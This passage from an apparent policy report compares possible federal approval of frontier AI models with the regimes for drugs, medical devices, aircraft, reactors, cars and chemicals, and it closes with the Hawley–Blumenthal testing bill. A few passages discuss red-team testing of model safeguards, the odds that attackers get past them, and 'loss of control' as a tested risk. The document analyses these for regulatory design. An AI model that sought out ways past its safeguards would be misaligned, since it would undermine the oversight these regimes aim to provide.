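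A challenger to those laws would have two more promising arguments. It could claim that a state is regulating a national market, since a developer that publishes a report for California publishes it for everyone. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding California's rules on how farmers must raise pigs for pork sold there, even though most of the farms were in other states. The challenger could also claim that the reports are compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The state could answer that test results and release dates are more factual than opinions about hate speech, but a company's judgement of catastrophic risk is also partly an opinion.

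Congress could override the state laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would displace some state rules, including rules on developing AI. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law as of early December 2026. If it passed one that added no duties of its own, developers would no longer have to publish these reports, but the permission they need to release a model would not change.

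New York and Illinois have planned for a federal standard. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter rules. Illinois would let them satisfy its whole law this way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. The voluntary White House accord would probably not qualify.

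## Drugs and medical devices: approval before sale

Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market until the federal government has approved an application for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the applications. The White House adviser who compared AI models to drugs in May 2026 was describing this system. The state AI laws, by contrast, let a developer publish a report and launch its model the same day.

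### Trials in people

Before testing a drug in people, a company must send the FDA its results from laboratory and animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. It can begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives these documents, without an approval letter, so at this stage the law requires notice and a waiting period. The FDA can stop the trial at any time through a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The agency must give its reasons in writing and must answer within 30 days if the company asks it to lift the hold.

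Companies usually run trials in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in roughly 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 provides early evidence of whether the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company gives the drug to more people only as it learns more about it.

### The standard of proof

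The application for approval contains full reports of the trials, the drug's ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA judges the drug only for the uses and doses described on that label.

The company has to prove that the drug is safe for those uses. The FDA must refuse the application if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell.

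Since *Public Law 87-781* (1962), the company has also needed "substantial evidence" that the drug works. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including trials in patients. The FDA may accept a single trial if other evidence confirms the result. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* requires trials to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. If blood pressure falls by 12 points in patients taking a new pill and by 4 points in those taking a placebo, only the 8-point difference counts in the drug's favour.

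### Decision, refusal and appeal

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the company agrees to a longer period. In practice, the agency works to goals it has negotiated with the industry, which pays fees that help fund the reviews. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, the agency aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the company waits about a year for a decision, or eight months with priority.

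The FDA mostly keeps to this timetable. Among fiscal 2024 applications for such drugs and biological products, it met the deadline for 38 of 40 priority reviews and 27 of the 29 standard reviews that had come due.

A refusal is often temporary. The FDA sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and apply again. The agency approved 76% of priority and 68% of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026) gives a first-round rate of 85%, but that figure covers only novel drugs that won approval.

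A company that disputes the FDA's reasons for refusing to approve a drug can request a formal hearing. If it loses, it has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to overturn the refusal. The court must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The drug normally stays off the market during the hearing and appeal.

Companies sometimes win court cases against the FDA. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the maker of Lutrexin because the FDA had withdrawn its 1952 approval of the drug without a hearing. The Supreme Court agreed a year later that the company was entitled to a hearing, but let the FDA deny hearings to companies without suitable studies. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4* still requires a company to support a hearing request about effectiveness with adequate and well-controlled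 trials.

After approval, the company must keep records, send reports to the FDA and get approval for major changes to the product. If new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, the FDA must withdraw its approval after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and offer a hearing afterwards.

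### Two routes for medical devices

The FDA regulates medical devices according to their risk. The strictest category, class III, covers devices that support life or could cause serious injury, such as implanted heart valves, when lighter rules cannot provide enough assurance that they are safe and effective. Under 21 U.S.C. 360e, these devices need FDA approval before they can be sold. The company must provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical studies.

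Most devices that need the FDA's consent take a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company can rely on the predicate instead of proving safety from scratch, and it often needs no clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older device. The company still has to wait for the FDA's decision, so 510(k) is a form of preclearance.

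| | New drug | Device needing premarket approval | Device using 510(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $4,600,753 with clinical data | $636,732 | $28,653 |
| Goal for a decision | 10 months, or 6 with priority | 180 days of FDA time, or 320 with an advisory panel | 90 days of FDA time |
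| Authorised in 2025 | 46 novel drugs | 41 | 3,238 |

The fees come from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The device counts come from a database search in *US FDA issues 2025 annual report* by Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers.

"FDA time" excludes the days the agency spends waiting for the company to answer questions, and those days can nearly double the total. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) reports that fiscal 2024 applications for premarket approval that did not go to a panel spent an average of 171 days with the FDA and 149 with the company. Eight of the 63 decisions were "not approvable". These figures include some applications for major changes to devices already on sale.

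An analyst cited by MedTech Dive (2026) found a much longer average, almost 599 days, for devices that received premarket approval in the first half of 2026. A few outliers raised that average, and the analyst grouped devices by approval date, while the FDA groups them by application date. The average for 510(k) devices was roughly 156 days.

### Why this is a licensing regime

Drug approval is a licensing regime because a company cannot legally sell its drug before approval, even if the trial results are perfect.

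Congress gave the drug system three other features that a licensing regime could lack. The company bears the burden of proof, so the drug stays off the market if doubt remains. The statute sets out the standard, which any company can read before spending money on trials. A company can challenge a refusal in court, on a written record.

The licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came with no such published standard.

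### What approval has prevented and what it has cost

Thalidomide is the best-known example of harm that drug approval prevented. In 1960, an American company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Officials counted 17 cases in the United States, where the company had given the drug to doctors as an experimental treatment. Withholding approval can therefore prevent serious harm, but one case is not enough to tell how often it does.

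Approval also keeps useful drugs from patients. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the 1962 law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he blamed the law for most of the drop. However, his comparison could not fully separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in the same period.

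Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that the American rules roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and that something common to both countries caused the rest of the decline.

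Faster reviews can reduce the harm from delay without removing the need for approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the resulting earlier access to drugs was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the possible loss from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. These estimates depend on economic assumptions about what earlier access is worth to patients. They support paying for more reviewers, but they do not show what would happen if companies could sell drugs without approval.

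Some dangers appear only after approval. Even a trial of 3,000 people will often miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) were withdrawn, received a new warning of the most serious kind or were the subject of an official safety alert. Only three were withdrawn.

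In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that could cause serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of these devices (71%) through 510(k) and given 21 (19%) premarket approval.

These figures, which critics of 510(k) often cite, do not show that a device cleared this way is more likely to fail. In 2025, 510(k) accounted for about 99% of the devices authorised by the two routes. If the proportion was similar in the earlier period, devices with premarket approval had a disproportionate share of serious recalls. That would not prove premarket approval useless, because it is used for the most dangerous devices.

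Kadakia and colleagues (2023) made a better comparison in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, tracing the predicates of 510(k) devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices with an identifiable predicate, 56 relied on one that had also had such a recall, 6.4 times the rate among similar devices without a serious recall. The study cannot prove that the older device caused the later fault, but it suggests that similarity to a product on sale is weak evidence of safety when that product has problems itself.

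An AI developer could propose a similar shortcut, asking to release a new model because it closely resembles an approved one. But a small change in training can give a model new abilities, so a regulator would need to test the new version as well as compare it with the old one.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

The idea of FDA-style approval for AI predates today's frontier models. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed them to be safe and effective. In *Safe before Sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed applying lessons from the FDA to general-purpose models. Regulators would have checkpoints during development and release, and developers would bear the burden of proof.

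The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the opposite in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023). They expected the cost of training capable models to fall, so a licence would not keep such models from people who ignored the law. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. Kimi K3, the Chinese rival to GPT-5.6 and Fable, supports the first point. An American licence could still prevent some harm from the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build at any given time.

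Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell took a more qualified view in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and many companies help turn a model into a finished service. But they thought better testing methods and experience with other AI rules might overcome some of these problems.

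### Defining the use

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, so it can accept severe side effects in a treatment for a deadly cancer and reject the same drug for headaches. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. One customer asks it to correct an essay, and another asks it to find flaws in a bank's software. A regulator would struggle to weigh the benefits of the first use against the risks of the second.

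One solution is to regulate each use of AI separately, as the FDA does in medicine. It has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to Emergo by UL. A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans can test it on scans with known diagnoses. This approach works for finished medical products, but it doesn't cover a general model that someone might use to attack a power grid.

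Another solution is to ignore effectiveness and set limits only on harm. American drug law took a similar approach from 1938 to 1962, when companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Customers can judge whether a frontier model writes good essays, and the government could test only for dangers such as help with weapons. The government would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is difficult without considering the benefits.

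### Measuring the harm

Drug trials often measure a clear result, such as blood pressure or survival. Researchers could run a similar experiment to see whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. They could give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills. But such a trial takes time, and a model that fails to help novices might still help an expert.

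Safeguards are even harder to test. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all fail. The testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below one in 1,000. A million similar attempts by users could still produce nearly 1,000 successes. Unlike patients in a trial, attackers also look for the methods the testers missed and can share whatever works.

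### Keeping up with updates

A drug stays largely the same after approval, while frontier models change every few months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If it had applied for approval that day on the timetable for a drug with a new active ingredient, it could have expected a decision around June 2027 under standard review, or around February 2027 under priority review. By November 2026 it had already released Fable 5.2.

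Approval regimes can handle changes to products that are already approved. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 1,667 requests for manufacturing changes that needed its prior approval, about ten times the number of new applications it reviewed under the same programme. It aims to decide these requests within four months, but some AI models are released less than four months apart.

Devices offer a more promising approach. Since December 2022, Congress has let device makers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. A company could describe how it will retrain its tumour-detection software, what tests each new version must pass and what it will do if a version fails. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A similar plan for a frontier model could cover routine bug fixes, but probably not a new round of training that might give the model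 unexpected abilities.

The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the product. If it approved only the model underlying both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it would treat the two as the same product, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. If its approval also covered the safeguards, the company might need permission to fix a weakness that attackers were already exploiting.

### Money for reviewers

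An AI regulator would need far more money than the government's testing centre has. The FDA estimates its base revenue from prescription drug fees at about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is roughly 100 times the higher published estimate of the centre's budget.

Fees could also help fund an AI regulator. If developers submitted 20 models a year and paid the drug rate of $4.6 million for each, the fees would total $92 million, about as much as the British institute's whole budget. The largest developers could easily afford this, but the regulator would depend on money from the companies it regulates. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports that fees already provide about half of the FDA's budget, and the agency negotiates its review goals with the companies that pay them.

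### A hold instead of an approval

The rule for human trials might suit frontier models better than the rule for selling drugs. A developer would send its test results to an agency, wait 30 days and then launch the model unless the agency ordered a hold. Unlike the voluntary scheme in EO 14409, this rule would let officials stop the launch. If they did, they would have to explain their reasons in writing and respond by a fixed deadline if the developer asked them to lift the hold.

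OpenAI and Anthropic had neither of these protections in June 2026. A hold would still be a strong power, close to preclearance, and Congress would have to pass a statute to create it. The statute would also have to define an unreasonable risk for a product that can be used for almost anything. Otherwise, officials could use holds as freely as the Commerce Department used its letter.

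## Aircraft, reactors, cars and chemicals: four other ways to control a launch

Federal law regulates aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and chemicals closely, but controls their launch at different points. A company needs permission before it starts building a commercial reactor. An aircraft maker needs approval of its design, and a chemical company has to wait for an official finding on each new substance, but a carmaker can sell a new model without approval.

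| | Legal test | Time before launch | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The design meets federal safety standards | No fixed limit; about five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | No certificate; up to $1 million for each knowing failure to disclose safety-critical information |
| Reactors | The plant will adequately protect public health and safety | Usually years | Refusal or loss of the licence; up to ten years in prison for wilfully using a reactor without one |
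| Cars | The maker certifies that the car meets published standards | No wait for approval | Recall at its own expense; up to $21,000 per vehicle |
| Chemicals | The substance is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, or the maker obeys an order that limits the risk | 90 days, extendable to 180, and longer if the agency is late | A ban or restrictions; up to $37,500 a day |

The fines for cars and chemicals are the amounts in the statutes, which agencies raise for inflation.

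### Aircraft: approval with the maker's help

Under section 44704 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, a new aircraft needs certificates at three stages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design after finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the agency's standards. A production certificate then lets the company build copies. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely.

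The law requires the FAA to issue a type certificate if the aircraft meets the required standards, so officials cannot reject a compliant design because they dislike the company. The company can also read the standards before it starts work.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* authorises it to certify aircraft and to delegate testing and inspection to qualified private people, many of whom work for the manufacturer. Since 2009, Boeing has paid an authorised unit of its own employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf.

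The 737 MAX showed how badly aircraft approval can go wrong. In 2012, Boeing applied to have the MAX approved as a modified 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

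On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 much the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator session, and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency.

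Delegation was only part of the problem, because Boeing also misled the government's own staff. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The group's report and airlines' manuals both omitted MCAS. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A larger FAA that delegated nothing would still have depended on Boeing to describe the software honestly.

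The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after many other countries had done so, and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

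### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but made it harder for a manufacturer to withhold information. It added most of the new rules to section 44704 in December 2020, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The maker of a large airliner must now give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS. It must also disclose how the system might fail and any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic.

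As the design changes, a company must also report new information that would materially alter what it has already told the FAA. The FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has become new or unusual enough to need closer attention. The flight manual must describe such systems and explain what pilots should do if one fails.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and the chance of a hearing. That is a small sum for Boeing, but the FAA must also revoke the airline transport pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on the manufacturer's behalf.

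The same 2020 law also requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it prohibits managers from interfering with their work. Congress also repealed a provision on design organisation certificates, which would have let companies do even more of the checking themselves.

There is a reasonable case for keeping delegation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no scheduled US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person, and the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees throughout. Engineers who work on a design every day may also notice problems that a visiting inspector would miss. But they help the regulator only if they can report those problems without damaging their careers.

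An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, because a developer knows far more about its model than outsiders can learn from a few weeks of testing. If the regulator relied on that testing to grant a licence, it could miss a failure the developer had seen months earlier. EO 14409 does not require developers to disclose known flaws in their models.

The 2020 law also has stricter rules on private conversations than the government's AI arrangements do. Applicants and FAA staff can appeal a certification decision within the agency. If a senior official talks privately with the company during an appeal, the official must disclose the conversation in the public record when the decision comes out. In 2026, by contrast, the public learned about the White House's discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from the press. The aviation system has its own gap, because courts cannot review decisions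 made in the FAA's internal appeals.

### Reactors: permission before construction

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to build or use a commercial reactor without a licence. Before issuing one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". It can fine an operator for each day of a violation, or suspend or revoke its licence.

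Under the older procedure, a company must first apply for a construction permit with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site, and later for an operating licence with the final design. The NRC's long-standing rules let a company clear and excavate land without a permit, but not lay the foundations of the buildings that matter for safety.

A company can instead apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, and the NRC must confirm that the plant has passed them before the operator loads fuel. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to build two more reactors. The NRC issued the licences in February 2012 and cleared the first reactor to load fuel in August 2022.

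In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. A shorter deadline would not change the Act's basic requirement.

One good reason to start so early is that a company cannot easily move a reactor away from a fault line or a city once it has poured the concrete. Another is that an operating reactor produces radioactive material that remains dangerous after it shuts down. Money is a third reason, and Supreme Court justices once disagreed about it.

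In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, permitted a company to build the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that the reactor could operate safely. A group of unions sued, arguing that the commission should have settled the safety question before issuing the permit, because it would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent heavily on construction. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld the permit. The majority reasoned that the company was building at its own risk and that the commission would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor ran.

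Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought that once the applicant had invested millions of dollars, momentum would favour it over the public. The commission later allowed the reactor to operate, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the accident does not prove that the money had influenced the decision. But Douglas had identified a weakness in any system where regulators make the main safety decision after the applicant has paid for the product.

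CAISI's tests and the scheme in EO 14409 both come at that late stage. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and testers then find that it can help someone make a pathogen. Officials would have to ask the company to delay or give up the income it expected. The weights would already exist, so a thief could steal them even if the company never released the model. A rule that applied only on launch day would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

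A reactor-style system would require permission before a large training run. The regulator could check how the company planned to protect the weights, isolate the model from outside networks and decide when to stop the run. Biden's 2023 order came closest to this in American policy, but it only required companies to report planned training runs.

Frontier AI models are harder to predict than reactors. Nuclear engineers can calculate much of how a reactor will behave from its design. AI developers can estimate a model's general performance before training, but they often cannot say which dangerous abilities it will have. A permit for a training run could therefore set conditions for security and containment, but it could not replace tests of the finished model. If officials refused permission whenever a model's dangerous abilities were uncertain, they might refuse nearly every frontier model.

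### Cars: strict standards without approval

A carmaker decides for itself whether a new car is legal to sell. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal standards for safety features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. According to NHTSA's guide for new manufacturers, each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The standards also outline the tests that show whether a vehicle complies.

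The manufacturer then certifies, on a permanent label fixed to the car, that the car meets every standard that applies to it. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance*, it may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important way. It must also send NHTSA the information needed to decode its vehicle identification numbers, normally 60 days before the first sale. This is only a duty to notify, and NHTSA does not use the 60 days to decide whether the car is safe.

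NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, states that the agency does not issue approval stickers, labels or certificates. The office buys cars from ordinary dealers, rather than asking manufacturers for samples, so that the test cars match those customers buy. Independent laboratories then test them. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it, check the instruments and question the laboratory staff. The agency may then press for a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, may hold a public hearing and make a formal finding.

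Manufacturers also have to look for problems themselves. A company that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and dealers, and usually fix the cars for free. Large manufacturers send the agency quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, which can reveal a defect before the company admits to one.

The U.S. Code's *Civil penalty* section sets a maximum fine of $21,000 for each violation, with each car counted separately, and $105 million for a related series of violations. A manufacturer reaches that cap at 5,000 cars, so if it sells a million defective ones, the maximum is $105 per car. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the current amounts, which have been raised for inflation. A company that refuses to give NHTSA required information can now owe up to $27,874 a day.

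General Motors hid a faulty ignition switch that could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags. Some employees knew about the defect for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars, eventually about 2.6 million of them, in February 2014. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company paid NHTSA a $35 million penalty, the most the law then allowed, or about $13 per car. It later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case, and Congress tripled the cap on civil penalties in 2015.

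Approval before sale might not have caught the switch, which could pass a test when new and fail later on the road. The European Union requires a national authority to approve each new type of car, so a product's danger does not by itself determine which system a government chooses. Self-certification lets American companies sell new designs sooner, but drivers may be the first to discover a defect.

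A developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model at all, but closed models suit this approach in one respect. Carmakers have to persuade millions of owners to visit a garage, while Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours. Carmakers can now repair some cars remotely, though. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to strengthen the checks on drivers using Autopilot, and sent the repair as a software update. But a quick repair may not work, and four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this one had.

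Congress could create a similar regime for AI, in which developers certified their models and an agency tested them after release. The regime would first need standards that a laboratory could apply. An inspector can measure a car's stopping distance, but there is no agreed way to measure how much help with a cyberattack is too much. The state laws on frontier models let developers set their own thresholds, so a developer certifies less under those laws than a carmaker does.

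A defective car usually injures a few people at a time, so the government can learn from the first crashes and prevent others. If the first serious misuse of a model could kill thousands, a recall would come too late for most of the victims. Self-certification therefore makes more sense for ordinary faults in models, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, than for help with biological weapons.

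### Chemicals: from a waiting period to a required finding

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The notice must include the chemical's structure, intended use, expected production, by-products and disposal. The company must also submit the health and environmental data it has, but it generally does not have to run new tests before filing.

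Until 2016, the notice started a time-limited EPA review, as the earlier text of the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* shows. The EPA could restrict the chemical if it found a problem. If the agency took no action within 90 days, Bloomberg Environment explains, it "dropped" the case and the company could begin production without the agency's approval.

On 22 June 2016 Congress reversed that rule. Under section 2604 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the company must still give 90 days' notice, but it cannot start production until the EPA has made a finding and taken any action the finding requires. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin immediately, even before the 90 days are over. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must act to protect people from that risk. If it has too little information to judge,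 it must issue an order that limits or prohibits the chemical until it knows more. The agency may not weigh the costs of a restriction when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause. If it still misses the deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee and must still finish the review. According to EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, nobody may manufacture the chemical in the meantime. The 1976 law required companies to notify the EPA and observe a waiting period, and the 2016 amendments turned this into preclearance.

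The change had a large effect on the agency's work. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* estimates that before 2016 it dropped about 80% of new chemicals from further review and made formal findings on the other 20%. It now has to make a finding on every notice that a company does not withdraw. From June 2016 to April 2025 it completed 2,267 cases:

- 777 chemicals (34%) could go on sale without restrictions.
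- 1,001 (44%) could go on sale with restrictions.
- 23 (1%) could not go on sale, or not without further information, though a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those orders.
- Companies withdrew the other 466 notices (21%).

The EPA therefore rarely blocks a chemical outright, but it often attaches conditions that a company would not have chosen. The figures don't measure how many injuries those conditions prevented.

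The main drawback has been delay. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond put the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, slightly below January's 584, and expected the agency to keep missing its deadlines (*TSCA Mid Year Update*, 2026). In an undated tally, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counted 453 pending new chemicals, of which 416 were past the 90-day limit and 307 had been held up for more than a year.

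Companies are responsible for some of the delay. Of the 427 full notices the EPA had under review on 1 April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Still, many companies have waited far longer than Congress intended. The House and Senate both considered draft changes to the law in early 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive. Companies can also ask the EPA for priority review of chemicals connected with certain data centre projects, so some suppliers to AI companies already need federal permission for their products.

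The law has exemptions that reduce the burden on companies. A company can make small quantities of a chemical for research without a full notice, and it can apply for a shorter, 30-day review if it plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. An AI law might copy the research exemption, but quantity is a poor guide to a model's danger because a single copy on a company's own servers can attack another company's network.

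### Ninety days and thirty days

The 90 days for chemicals and the 30 days in EO 14409 look similar, but only the chemical rule binds the company.

Suppose a chemical company sends the EPA a notice on 1 March 2027. The 90-day review ends on 30 May, or on 28 August if the agency uses its full extension. Under the law before 2016, the company could have begun production on 30 May if the EPA had not extended the review or taken action. Now it has to wait for a finding, even if that takes until 2028. If it starts early, it faces a fine for each day it breaks the law and could be prosecuted if it did so knowingly.

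An AI developer that gave the government a model on the same day would not have to wait for a finding, or even for the 30 days to end.

If Congress made the 30 days compulsory, it would have to decide what happens when the agency doesn't respond in time. Allowing release by default would let developers release untested models whenever the testers were too busy, while requiring an approval could hold up a safe model for months behind others, and the developer might have replaced it by then. The EPA has operated under both rules, and the second produced its backlog even though the agency receives only about 500 submissions a year.

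## Bills that would require federal permission, and the objections to them

Congress could require permission by statute, and members of both parties have proposed bills that would make testing of frontier models mandatory. None had become law by early December 2026. Most would let the developer decide whether to release a model, so they would not create a federal approval system like the one for drugs or nuclear reactors.

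### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes closest to requiring a licence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The bill would require anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The duty would begin when a developer took steps to start training. The bill has no revenue threshold, so a start-up would have the same duties as Google.

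The department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights. Its testers would try to get past the safeguards, collect data on how likely the model was to cause incidents such as a loss of control, and give the developer a formal report.

Section 4(b) would prohibit anyone from deploying such a model without complying with these duties. "Deploying" means selling the model, giving outsiders access to it or publishing its weights, but not using it inside the company. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation, with no upper limit.

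Congress would keep some control over the programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Within 360 days the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

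The bill would make testing compulsory but would not require a licence. It sets no passing score and puts no official in charge of approving models, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even with a very poor test report.

However, the bill does not define what it means to "participate", limit how much the department can request or set a deadline for the tests. If the department counted a developer as participating only once the tests were over, and the testers were six months behind, the developer would have to wait six months, which in practice would be close to preclearance. *Review* (2025), a post on the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the bill provides no new funding, which makes such a backlog more likely. It called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation.

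In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill treats licensing as only one option for Congress to consider after the government has gathered evidence.

### Other proposals in Congress

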